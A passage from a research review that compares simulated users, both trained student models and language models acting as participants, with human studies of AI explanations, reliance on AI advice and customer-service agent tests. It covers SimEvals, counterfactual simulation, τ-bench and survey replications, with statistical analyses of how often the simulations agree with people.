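Besides LIME, the explanations included SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, and Anchors, which gives a rule that is sufficient for the prediction. A GAM is a system whose prediction is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, so those effects can serve as the explanation. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, with the readers' scores taken from the largest amount of data tested:

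| Task | Explanation | Trained reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Effect of a change | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Data error | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
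| | Prediction only | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

Agreement is clearest on the furniture task, where LIME is far ahead for both the reader and the people. Its lead over every other condition in the human study is statistically significant (p = 0.007 or less). But LIME did little for people looking for the data error, where SHAP and GAM both beat it (p of about 0.04), and the readers showed the same reversal.

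On the furniture task, both the student model and people did best with LIME, but it raised the model's accuracy by 39 points and people's by only 21. The order of the other three conditions also differed. The model was most accurate with SHAP, then GAM, then no explanation, while people did best with no explanation and worst with SHAP. None of the differences among these three was significant in the human study, so the data neither confirm nor refute the model's order. In the data-error task, people who saw only the system's predictions scored 40.7%, below the 50% expected by chance. SHAP's apparent gain of 27 points partly reflects this low baseline, since people with SHAP scored only 17 points above chance.

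Agreement on the census task is less convincing. The human intervals overlap, and only LIME's gain of 11 points over no explanation was significant (p = 0.014). Hase and Bansal tested five methods, and a simple correction for five comparisons would raise that p-value to 0.07. Chen and colleagues also left three of the five out of the simulation because none had outperformed the standard methods. By their figures, people gained 5.3, 1.7 and 0.3 points from those three, compared with 5.0 from Anchors. Including them would have tested whether the student model could rank explanations of similar usefulness.

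The reader also had an advantage on this task because it was given an explanation of each test case, while Hase and Bansal's participants were not. The LIME explanation included the output of LIME's own approximate model, which is close to the answer. When the reader received only LIME's weights, it scored 91.8% after 100 training examples, compared with 94.7% with Anchors. LIME was also behind after 16 examples, the number the human participants had seen, and after 32. It was ahead only after 1,000.

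### Why SimEvals matched people and trained students did not

The size of the effect explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues had about twice as many people per condition as Pruthi and colleagues, but their human study was still imprecise. On the furniture task, if people's results with an explanation varied as much as they did with LIME, the explanation had to beat no explanation by roughly 13 points for the study to detect a difference. LIME beat no explanation by 21 points. If the true effect had been 3 points, as it was for the BERT student, the study would probably have found no difference either.

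The furniture task made large effects possible because recipients had little to rely on except the explanation. Every question used a different pricing formula, so nobody could learn one formula and apply it to the rest. By contrast, people can judge whether a film review is favourable without an explanation, and the BERT student reached 92.6% agreement without highlights, so it could gain at most 7.4 points.

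Chen and colleagues point instead to whether the protocols match. Pruthi and colleagues' student models learned from up to 8,000 reviews, while the human participants studied 40. The models also used highlights through a penalty or an extra training task, and took a different test. These differences make it hard to interpret a disagreement between models and people. However, matching protocols doesn't guarantee agreement, and the two sometimes agree without it. Treviso and Martins gave their reader model and their participants the same words, yet the best explainer for one was the worst for the other. On the census task, SimEvals agreed with people even though the reader model had explanations at test time and the people had none.

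Some of the match also came from adjusting the human study. In pilots of the furniture task, people struggled with three or more measurements, so the final version had two. The pilot instructions said that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, and they applied that rule instead of learning from the feedback. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition so that people would work out their own strategy, as the reader does. This makes sense for testing whether people can learn to use an explanation, but people who use explanation tools at work usually get definitions and seldom get 15 practice questions with the right answers.

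The simulation did help the researchers design the human study. In the data-error task, simulated readers that saw ten or fewer individuals per question did markedly worse than those that saw 100. The researchers therefore showed people plots of 1,000 individuals, and avoided paying for a study that gave participants too little information.

### Information present and information usable

A trained reader's score reflects the information in an explanation, but a person's score reflects only the part they can use. In the furniture task, LIME approximates the system near the item with a straight line, so the sign of the weight on length shows whether a longer item would cost more. SHAP measures how much the item's current length contributes to its price, which does not determine whether the price would rise or fall if the length increased. The trained reader learned LIME's rule almost at once,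 scoring 92.9% after four examples. People's scores with LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, about twice that in the other conditions. Their average of 69.4% combines many participants who learned to use LIME's weights with others who did not.

A low score for a good reader is therefore more informative than a high one. If a reader with thousands of examples gains nothing from an explanation, people are unlikely to gain much, unless they have relevant knowledge that the reader lacks. But people may gain little or nothing even when the reader gains a lot. SimEvals is better suited to discarding explanations than to choosing the best of those that remain.

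Even a low score can mislead if the student model learns poorly. When Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, accuracy with LIME on the furniture task was 48% after 16 examples, the same as with every other explanation. After 64 examples it was 99.6%. LIME was the only explanation that helped the human participants, who had about 16 examples, but a researcher who tested only LightGBM with that many would have discarded it.

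Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested people on a classifier so simple that an explanation could describe it almost completely. It was a linear model that separates fake hotel reviews from genuine ones by adding up a weight for each word. People are only about 60% accurate at spotting the fakes themselves, so participants could not do well just by judging the reviews. They guessed the classifier's label for 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. After each guess, they edited the review to reduce the classifier's confidence and saw the effect of every change. During training, one group also saw each word's weight as a highlight.

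The 173 participants in the whole study made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the system's response to about 225 texts. People who had seen the weights guessed 54.5% of verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. After adjusting for the set of reviews each person saw, the estimated effect was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 6.7). A large gain is unlikely, but a gain as small as the BERT student's in the film-review experiment remains possible. LIME and integrated gradients also did not improve people's guesses about a second classifier, which was built on BERT.

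The editing task gave a different result. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate the BERT classifier, then showed people the linear model's word weights and a list of the 20 strongest words for each verdict. After these aids were removed, people who had trained with them reversed the classifier's verdict on 32% of the test reviews they edited, against 12% for people who had trained without explanations. Yet they were no better at guessing the classifier's verdict (55.7% correct against 57.1%). They had learned some words that influence the classifier, but not how all the words in a review combine to produce a verdict. A student model that matched their guesses would show no gain from the explanations, so scoring only its predictions would miss that people had learned to edit reviews more effectively.

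## Do language models playing participants reproduce studies of explanations?

Researchers have tested simulated users by giving them the tasks from finished human studies and checking whether their answers lead to the same conclusions. The results so far moderately support using simulated users to tell apart explanations whose effects on people differ a lot. They give little support for ranking explanations with similar effects, and almost none for estimating how much an explanation helps.

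### One study repeated with seven models

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023). Participants saw an app's predictions about either a familiar subject (whether a driver is over the alcohol limit) or an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical is safe). The explanations were either causal, stating what led to the prediction, or counterfactual, stating what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases. They then predicted the app's verdicts on 16 new cases, without explanations, and rated their confidence.

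Celar and Byrne tested the effects of familiarity and explanation type, and the interaction between them, on each of the three measures, which gave nine statistical conclusions. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of them. All seven models did best on the prediction measure, where Qwen 2 72B matched every conclusion, and worst on confidence. Size did not reliably predict how well a model matched people, since the Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion.

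Matching six of the nine conclusions is not far above what luck could produce. A guesser with a 50% chance of matching each conclusion would match six or more 25% of the time, and the best of seven independent guessers would do so 87% of the time. If the guessers instead pick at random from three possible outcomes (higher, lower or no difference), these figures fall to 4% and 26%.

The results depended on whether the model had memory and how repeated runs were handled. With memory, the model could see the whole conversation, including its earlier answers, much as a participant would remember them. Without memory, it answered each question separately, with the first 16 cases supplied as examples when it had to predict. Models with memory generally came closer to the human conclusions, but their results varied more. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also compared treating each run as a separate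 participant with averaging several runs into one. Averaging improved the match in 11 of 14 combinations of model and memory setting, and left the other three unchanged.

The improvement from averaging does not show that averaged runs resemble people. Averaging removes random variation, so even a very small difference between conditions can become statistically significant. If people also showed a significant difference, the result counts as a match even when the two effects differ greatly in size. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it could not test whether an accuracy gain from explanations transfers.

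### Five studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies, each concerned with a different use of explanations:

- Teaching. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol. On new cases, people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither. Because the models had probably seen the blood-alcohol formula, Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features. Each model studied five labelled examples, with or without explanations, and answered 300 questions.
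- Reliance. Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people judge from census data whether someone had a high income. People did best when AI advice came with similar past cases, less well in the control condition, and worst when the advice came with a list of influential features. The original cases were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues reconstructed them. Each model gave 416 answers per condition.
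- Engagement. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed people a film recommendation with one of 21 explanations and asked how likely they were to see the film, on a scale from 1 to 7. The original materials are lost, so the models rated only the six conditions that the published paper describes in detail. A placeholder replaced the film's title.
- Model improvement. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare professionals to improve a classifier by editing its training data. Their dashboards explained the data, the classifier or both. People did best with both and worst with the classifier alone. Each simulated user had five attempts at a similar job, using a public dataset on diabetes.
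- Recourse. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) asked people to imagine that an AI system had rejected their loan application, and to rate how willing they were to make changes that would reverse the decision. People were less willing when the changes were larger. Without the original materials, Kenny and colleagues generated 200 plans for 39 applicants from German credit records.

For the first four studies, the score is the rank correlation between the model's average results and people's, where −1 would mean the reverse order. For recourse, the score is the correlation between how small the changes in a plan are and how willing the model is to make them.

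| Model | Teaching | Reliance | Engagement | Model improvement | Recourse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
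| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
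| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Every model's overall score was positive, but newer and larger models did not consistently do better. Models that did well on one task also did not always do well on another. For example, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet reproduced the human order exactly for teaching and reliance but got most of it wrong for model improvement.

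### How much of the agreement could be chance?

Teaching, reliance and model improvement each had only three conditions, which allow six possible orders:

| Model's order | Number of orders | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring conditions swapped | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best condition moved to last, or worst to first | 2 | −0.5 |
| Reverse of people's | 1 | −1 |

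A random order therefore has a one-in-two chance of scoring 0.5 or more and a one-in-six chance of scoring 1. An order can score 0.5 with the wrong explanation ranked first, because swapping the top two conditions gives that score.

Across these three studies, the models scored at least 0.5 in 39 of 42 cases, compared with 21 expected from random orders. They matched people's order exactly in 18 cases, compared with an expected seven. This would be strong evidence if the 42 results were independent, but the models received the same materials and probably learned from much of the same text. In the extreme case, if all 14 models gave the same random order in each study, they would all score at least 0.5 in all three studies one time in eight.

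Kenny and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals as if the human order were certain. For teaching, GPT-5's interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, so more answers from GPT-5 would probably give the same order, but more people might give a different one. The gaps between the human averages were only 2.2 and 2.4 points. If each average had a standard error of two points and the true averages were exactly as measured, a repeat of the study with new people would give the same order only about 59% of the time.

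Counterfactual explanations also gave models an advantage in the teaching task that may have little to do with how people use such explanations. Each one showed a changed version of an example with the opposite label, so a model in that condition received ten labelled cases instead of five. Any learner that benefits from more data would tend to do best in that condition.

In the reliance task, the control condition had no AI advice. A difference from control therefore combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice, which was right in about 62% of cases. Comparing the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem.

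The original reliance study had a second task, in which people identified someone's profession from a short biography. Kenny and colleagues left it out of the main score because the models were already very accurate without help and had little room to improve. That is reasonable when the aim is to see how models respond to explanations, but a researcher testing explanations on a new text task may face the same problem, and the average of 0.65 does not reflect that risk.

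For model improvement, only five of the 14 models had a confidence interval entirely above zero. The simulated users measured their progress on 116 patients, so one more correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 0.86 percentage points. Of the 420 fourth attempts reviewed, only 40 beat the best earlier result, 19 of them by one patient.

The engagement result is harder to attribute to chance. Eleven of the 14 models scored at least 0.75, a score that a random order of the six conditions would reach about 5% of the time. Recall of the published results is also unlikely to explain it, at least for GPT-4o. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the original ratings, its answers correlated at only 0.21 with the real ones. However, five of the six human averages lie between 4.93 and 5.25, while the sixth is 3.94. A model that put the worst explanation last and ordered the rest at random would score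 0.43 on average. The task also measures whether an explanation persuades people to see a film, not whether it makes them more accurate.

The recourse score shows that models, like people, are less willing to make larger changes, but it does not measure how closely models agree with people. In the human study this relationship was moderate, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like people than one with 0.5, even though it scores higher.

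### Predicting answers to altered questions

The studies so far compare how conditions rank. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also compared the sizes of accuracy gains, using counterfactual simulation with yes-or-no questions. For instance, a recipient might see a language model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car.

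Hong and Roth tested explanations from three models and produced the altered questions in seven ways. Language models generated three sets, and the others came from edits such as replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact. Two language models, the judges, predicted the explaining model's answers. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

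Twenty-eight student volunteers did the same task with GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Much of the difference between the judges' gains and people's comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. The effect is visible in the results for GPT-4's explanations, averaged here over all the kinds of explanation and altered question:

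| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, without → with explanations | 53% → 84% | 65% → 82% | 100% → 100% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 84% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 61% → 63% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 44% → 74% | 55% → 72% | 61% → 63% |

When the judges did answer, explanations raised their accuracy by only two to three points, about the same as for people. This understates the gain, because with explanations the judges also answered many questions they had previously declined, and these were probably harder.

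A fair comparison would have required the judges to answer every question. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined, GPT-4's explanations would have raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 15 points and the stronger judge's by about 9. If they had been as accurate on the questions they declined as on those they answered, the gains would have been about 2 and 3 points. The true gains probably lie between these extremes, so the explanations may have helped the judges much more than they helped people, or only slightly more.

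The human gain is also uncertain. If the 700 human answers with explanations and the 700 without were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −3 to +7 points. As in Hase and Bansal's study, participants saw the same material twice, so practice may have contributed to the gain. They also answered questions about only 50 of the original items, while the judges' averages cover the full dataset.

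Participants' written comments suggest why their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For instance, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

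On the items that people answered, the weaker judge gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge agreed with people about 57% of the time on average in both conditions. Random answers would agree half the time, so neither judge was good at predicting which questions people would get right or wrong.

### Why other studies report closer agreement

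In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual simulation for explanations in ordinary language. (A different group developed SimEvals.) In one example, GPT-4's answer is that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most people there are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gives the opposite answer. The main measure is precision, the share of such expectations that turn out to be right.

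To reduce the cost of this test, the researchers asked whether a language model could take the reader's place. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. (If yes and no are equally common, the 60% agreement in Hong and Roth's study corresponds to a kappa of 0.2.) Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, later did the same for longer outputs, with three student annotators per task. The model in the reader's place was GPT-4 in the first study and GPT-4 Turbo in the second:

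| Study | Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In three of the four tasks, the model agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, or slightly more. An older model, GPT-3, did much worse in the 2023 study, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.06. But people hardly agreed with each other on the choice between replies, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

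These recipients had a narrower task than Hong and Roth's volunteers. In the 2023 study, people had to pass a test on the instructions before judging whether the explanation logically implied an answer to the new question, and they could say that it implied none. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because unguided readers drew different conclusions from the same explanation. The annotators in the 2025 study checked whether each point in an explanation appeared in a new document and in the model's summary of it. The high agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can apply such a rule about as consistently as people, but not that it reacts to an explanation as someone without the rule would.

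Neither study had a condition without explanations, so neither measured an accuracy gain.

The 2025 study does allow a rough check on rankings, because Limpijankit and colleagues ran one evaluation with human annotators and a larger one with GPT-4 Turbo in their place. Both compared reasoning written before the answer with a justification written after it. The figures below give the precision of explanations by GPT-4 models:

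| Explanation | Human annotators | GPT-4 Turbo as annotator |
|---|---|---|
| News, reasoning before | 81% | 84% |
| News, justification after | 89% | 78% |
| Medical, reasoning before | 51% | 46% |
| Medical, justification after | 59% | 65% |

Human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo both rated explanations of news summaries as more precise than explanations of medical suggestions. But for news, people rated the justification eight points higher than the earlier reasoning, while GPT-4 Turbo rated it six points lower. This reversal may be noise, because the two evaluations used different samples of explanations and the human evaluation was small. Still, we should expect this kind of error when two explanation methods are close.

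### Simulated users that hardly use the explanation

A simulated user can also produce a ranking without relying much on the explanations. Poché and colleagues studied this without human participants, using forward simulation of text classifiers. The explanations were highlighted words, written justifications, or lists of concepts that the classifier appeared to use. As in several earlier studies, the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases.

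The simulated users scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task description and the class names. To reach 70%, a model must make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the cases the classifier gets wrong. The models thus predicted many of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Adding explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four language models but did not improve those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

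Even very different explanations could produce the same score. In a task that involved classifying biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods averaged 71.2%. A researcher who saw only these scores could conclude that the methods were equally good, even though the models may have been classifying the biographies on their own.

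One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class 0", so that a model has to learn from the examples and explanations. But then an explanation can score well by giving away what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues created an empty method that explains "Class 0" with the single word "surgeon" and gives no information about how the classifier works. It beat every real method. They recommend including an empty method in any test with hidden names, and choosing tasks that a language model cannot easily solve by itself. Their simulated users had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make more use of explanations.

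### Which kinds of validity the results support

The best-supported use of simulated participants is coarse screening. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four studies by Kenny and colleagues, more models reproduced the human order when the human averages were further apart (a correlation of 0.54). This fits the requirement that errors differ by less than the human gap, although the pairs share conditions and 14 of them come from the engagement study. Researchers might therefore reasonably use simulated participants to drop an explanation that does far worse than the others, but should not use them to choose between two with similar results.

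The evidence about gains is weaker. The teaching study included a condition without explanations, and most models ranked it last, as people did. This gives some support to the claim that simulated users gain when people gain, but it comes from one human study with small differences, and the task gave the counterfactual condition extra examples. The only direct comparison of the size of the gain is Hong and Roth's, and its result depends on how one treats a judge's refusal to guess. None of these experiments trained an explainer against a simulated user, so they provide no evidence about whether the simulated user's score would be a safe reward.

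## Do simulated users trust and use AI systems as people do?

An explanation helps only someone who reads it and acts on it. A simulated user therefore also has to match people in how readily they follow an AI system, how much effort they make, and how they react when something goes wrong. Comparisons with people have found large differences in all three. As in the studies of explanations, simulated users often rank very different conditions in the same order as people do, but respond more or less strongly. They also tend to be more cooperative and diligent than people. Few of these comparisons involve explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of explanations.

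### Where simulated users already replace people

In *LLM-Based Evaluation Methodology of Explanation Strategies*, Soyarar, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models invented records of users' behaviour and asked them to rate an AI system's explanations as those users would. The models rated the explanations' clarity, accuracy, persuasiveness and effect on decisions. This method saves money and avoids the privacy rules that apply to real users' data. The researchers report that the ratings were structured and consistent, but consistent ratings may still differ from those people would give.

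Such ratings can also train the system that writes the explanations. Earlier systems for explaining product recommendations learned to imitate sentences from customers' reviews, so they were penalized for departing from the review even when the new sentence was better. *HF4Rec* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in the customer's place. The model receives relevant parts of the customer's history, infers what that customer would want from an explanation, and scores new explanations for qualities such as informativeness and persuasiveness. The scores then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. They do not measure an accuracy gain, since a persuasive explanation may lead a customer to buy something they will dislike.

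Developers test AI agents on simulated customers. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model follows instructions to play a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent talks with this customer and has to carry out the request by changing a shop's or an airline's database. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers in simulated studies.

Simulated respondents also answer surveys. Product teams use them to decide which features to build, and marketers use them to try out messages, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). The researchers had four models answer questions from two large public surveys.

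### Relying on an answer or looking it up

The most direct test of reliance is a replication that Wang and Hu published in October 2026. Models read the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and use it to decide whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. The original study, *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), presented this choice to people as a trivia game. Relying on the agent earns points if it is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking the answer up scores zero.

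In the part that Wang and Hu repeated, people played with agents that specialised in college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion or law. Each agent answered 18 questions, of which four had a confident opening, ten a moderate one and four a doubtful one. This gives 90 questions and 15 human reliance rates. The original paper does not list which opening went with which question, so in their main test Wang and Hu gave the models every question with all three. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to relying on the agent. Averaged over the five subjects, the rates were:

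| Opening | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 87% | 43% | 35% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% |
| Doubtful | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Both models relied less as the wording became less confident, as people did, but they responded much less strongly. Mistral Small came closest to the human rates, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. Tossing a coin for every decision would have given an error of 27 points, which is smaller than Qwen 72B's error of 31. A repeat of the human study would have an expected error of 2.5 points.

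Smaller models, which gave one-word decisions in a separate test, were more extreme. The smallest always looked the answer up. Phi 3.5 mini relied on 66% to 93% of doubtful replies, depending on the subject, far more than people did.

The models also exaggerated some differences between subjects. With confident wording, people relied on the mathematics agent 7 points more often than on the law agent, but for Qwen 72B the gap was 53 points. Mistral Small had the smallest error of the models on such comparisons, at 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, and a repeat human study would be expected to give 3.5. Swapping the order of the two options changed the models' rates by 4 to 8 points on average, about as much as the subject changed people's rates.

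Asking a model to play different kinds of people did not solve the problem. Wang and Hu described eight players who differed in trivia knowledge, habit of checking answers and use of chat assistants. For Phi 3.5 mini, these descriptions cut the error in reliance rates from 38 to 20 points but raised the error in comparisons between subjects from 10 to 17. In Li and Ji's climate experiment, a prompt chosen to fit people's answers better also made the estimated effects less accurate.

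In the original study, the law agent answered only law questions, so a difference between subjects could come from the questions or from the agent's advertised specialty. Wang and Hu separated the two by showing three models each question under all five specialties. For Mistral Small, with confident wording, average reliance over all 90 questions differed by only 0.4 points between the mathematics and law labels. But reliance was 13.3 points higher when the label matched the question's subject than when it did not. Each label raised reliance on questions in its subject and lowered it on others, so the effects cancelled in the average. A test of explanations that averages over many cases could miss an important cue in the same way. There are no human data for this comparison, so we don't know whether people would respond to the labels as the models did.

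All the models in the replication date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The newer models in Kenny and colleagues' reliance task ranked the conditions fairly well, but that task measured how accurate the final decisions were, not how often participants followed the advice. The human data also don't include individual choices, so the estimates for a repeat study are approximate.

Some of the mismatch may come from the models' lack of history with the agent. Wang and Hu gave the models a new conversation for every question, while people played many rounds. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied less on a moderately confident reply if the agent usually sounded very sure than if it usually sounded unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on AI advice from the first trial (83% in one experiment)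 but adjusted to its reliability when they learned the correct answers. A simulated user that starts afresh each time cannot adjust to the agent's usual confidence or accuracy.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated shoppers with people. About 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers chose tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, from none to all five.

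Within individual levels, the agent's success rates with simulated users and with American participants differed by 15 points on average. The averages across all levels were closer: 50% with simulated users, a figure set by design, and 45% with the American participants. The agent succeeded with people on 31% of the tasks that it had always failed with simulated users, and on only 39% of those that it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

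Part of this mismatch is due to chance, because a task that fails five times may succeed on the sixth. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time on a sixth run, and tasks with three successes about 57%. Chance would then explain almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap on the moderate ones.

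An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

A single simulated success rate also does not show differences between groups. The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts by white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39% of attempts by Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 12 points for the white group and 20 points for the Black group. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52% for the white group and 33% for the Black group, although the 33% figure comes from only 22 participants.

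Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations from each group and attributed 49% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with people. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, for example because the user misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who tested only on simulated users would see fewer of these misunderstandings, which a clear explanation might prevent.

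*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give complete information at the start, while people often left things out. The simulated users were also more polite and complained less. As a simulated user, GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

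Participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.1 points higher than people's for how human-like the agent was and 0.8 points higher for willingness to use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as completed. Using its ratings in place of people's would overstate how much people like an agent and understate how often they get what they want.

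Prompting did not easily fix these differences. When the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100 on a test of 50 tasks.

*InterviewPlayground* had better results. Its simulated studies of AI interviewers correlated strongly with human studies on 10 of 12 measures (0.74 to 1), and even models with only 4 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.83 across all the measures. This is compatible with the large errors in success rates on τ-bench, because errors that are the same for every interviewer don't change a correlation or a ranking. *InterviewPlayground* cautions against judging subjective experiences without human data.

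### Opposite conclusions from the same experiment

Differences in effort can change which system appears to work. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested an AI system that summarises articles and tries to learn the user's style. The user edits each summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television. One version uses the last five edited summaries as examples, another keeps a written list of the user's preferences, and a third learns nothing.

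With GPT-4o as the user, both learning methods beat the third version after a single edited summary. Among the 30 people in the human study's final sample, however, summaries did not improve significantly over ten rounds when the system learned from examples. They did when it kept a list of preferences, but Gröner and Chiou doubt that the method was responsible. Participants waited longer with it, more of them dropped out or failed the quality checks, and those who remained mostly deleted sentences. The researchers concluded that neither method was worth the extra computation.

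The human study is weak evidence that the methods do not work, because each version had only 8 to 13 users and a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The difference between GPT-4o's editing and people's is clearer. For the children's audience, summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) after GPT-4o edited them and 88 after people did. GPT-4o also rewrote more consistently, which gave the system a clearer pattern to learn. The gap in effort may be larger in ordinary use, since Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged.

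### Exaggerated differences between groups

The survey study by Chen and colleagues used data on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted each respondent's answers from their age, sex, education and other characteristics. When a model gave a probability for each option instead of a single answer, its overall distribution of answers for the American survey was close to the real one.

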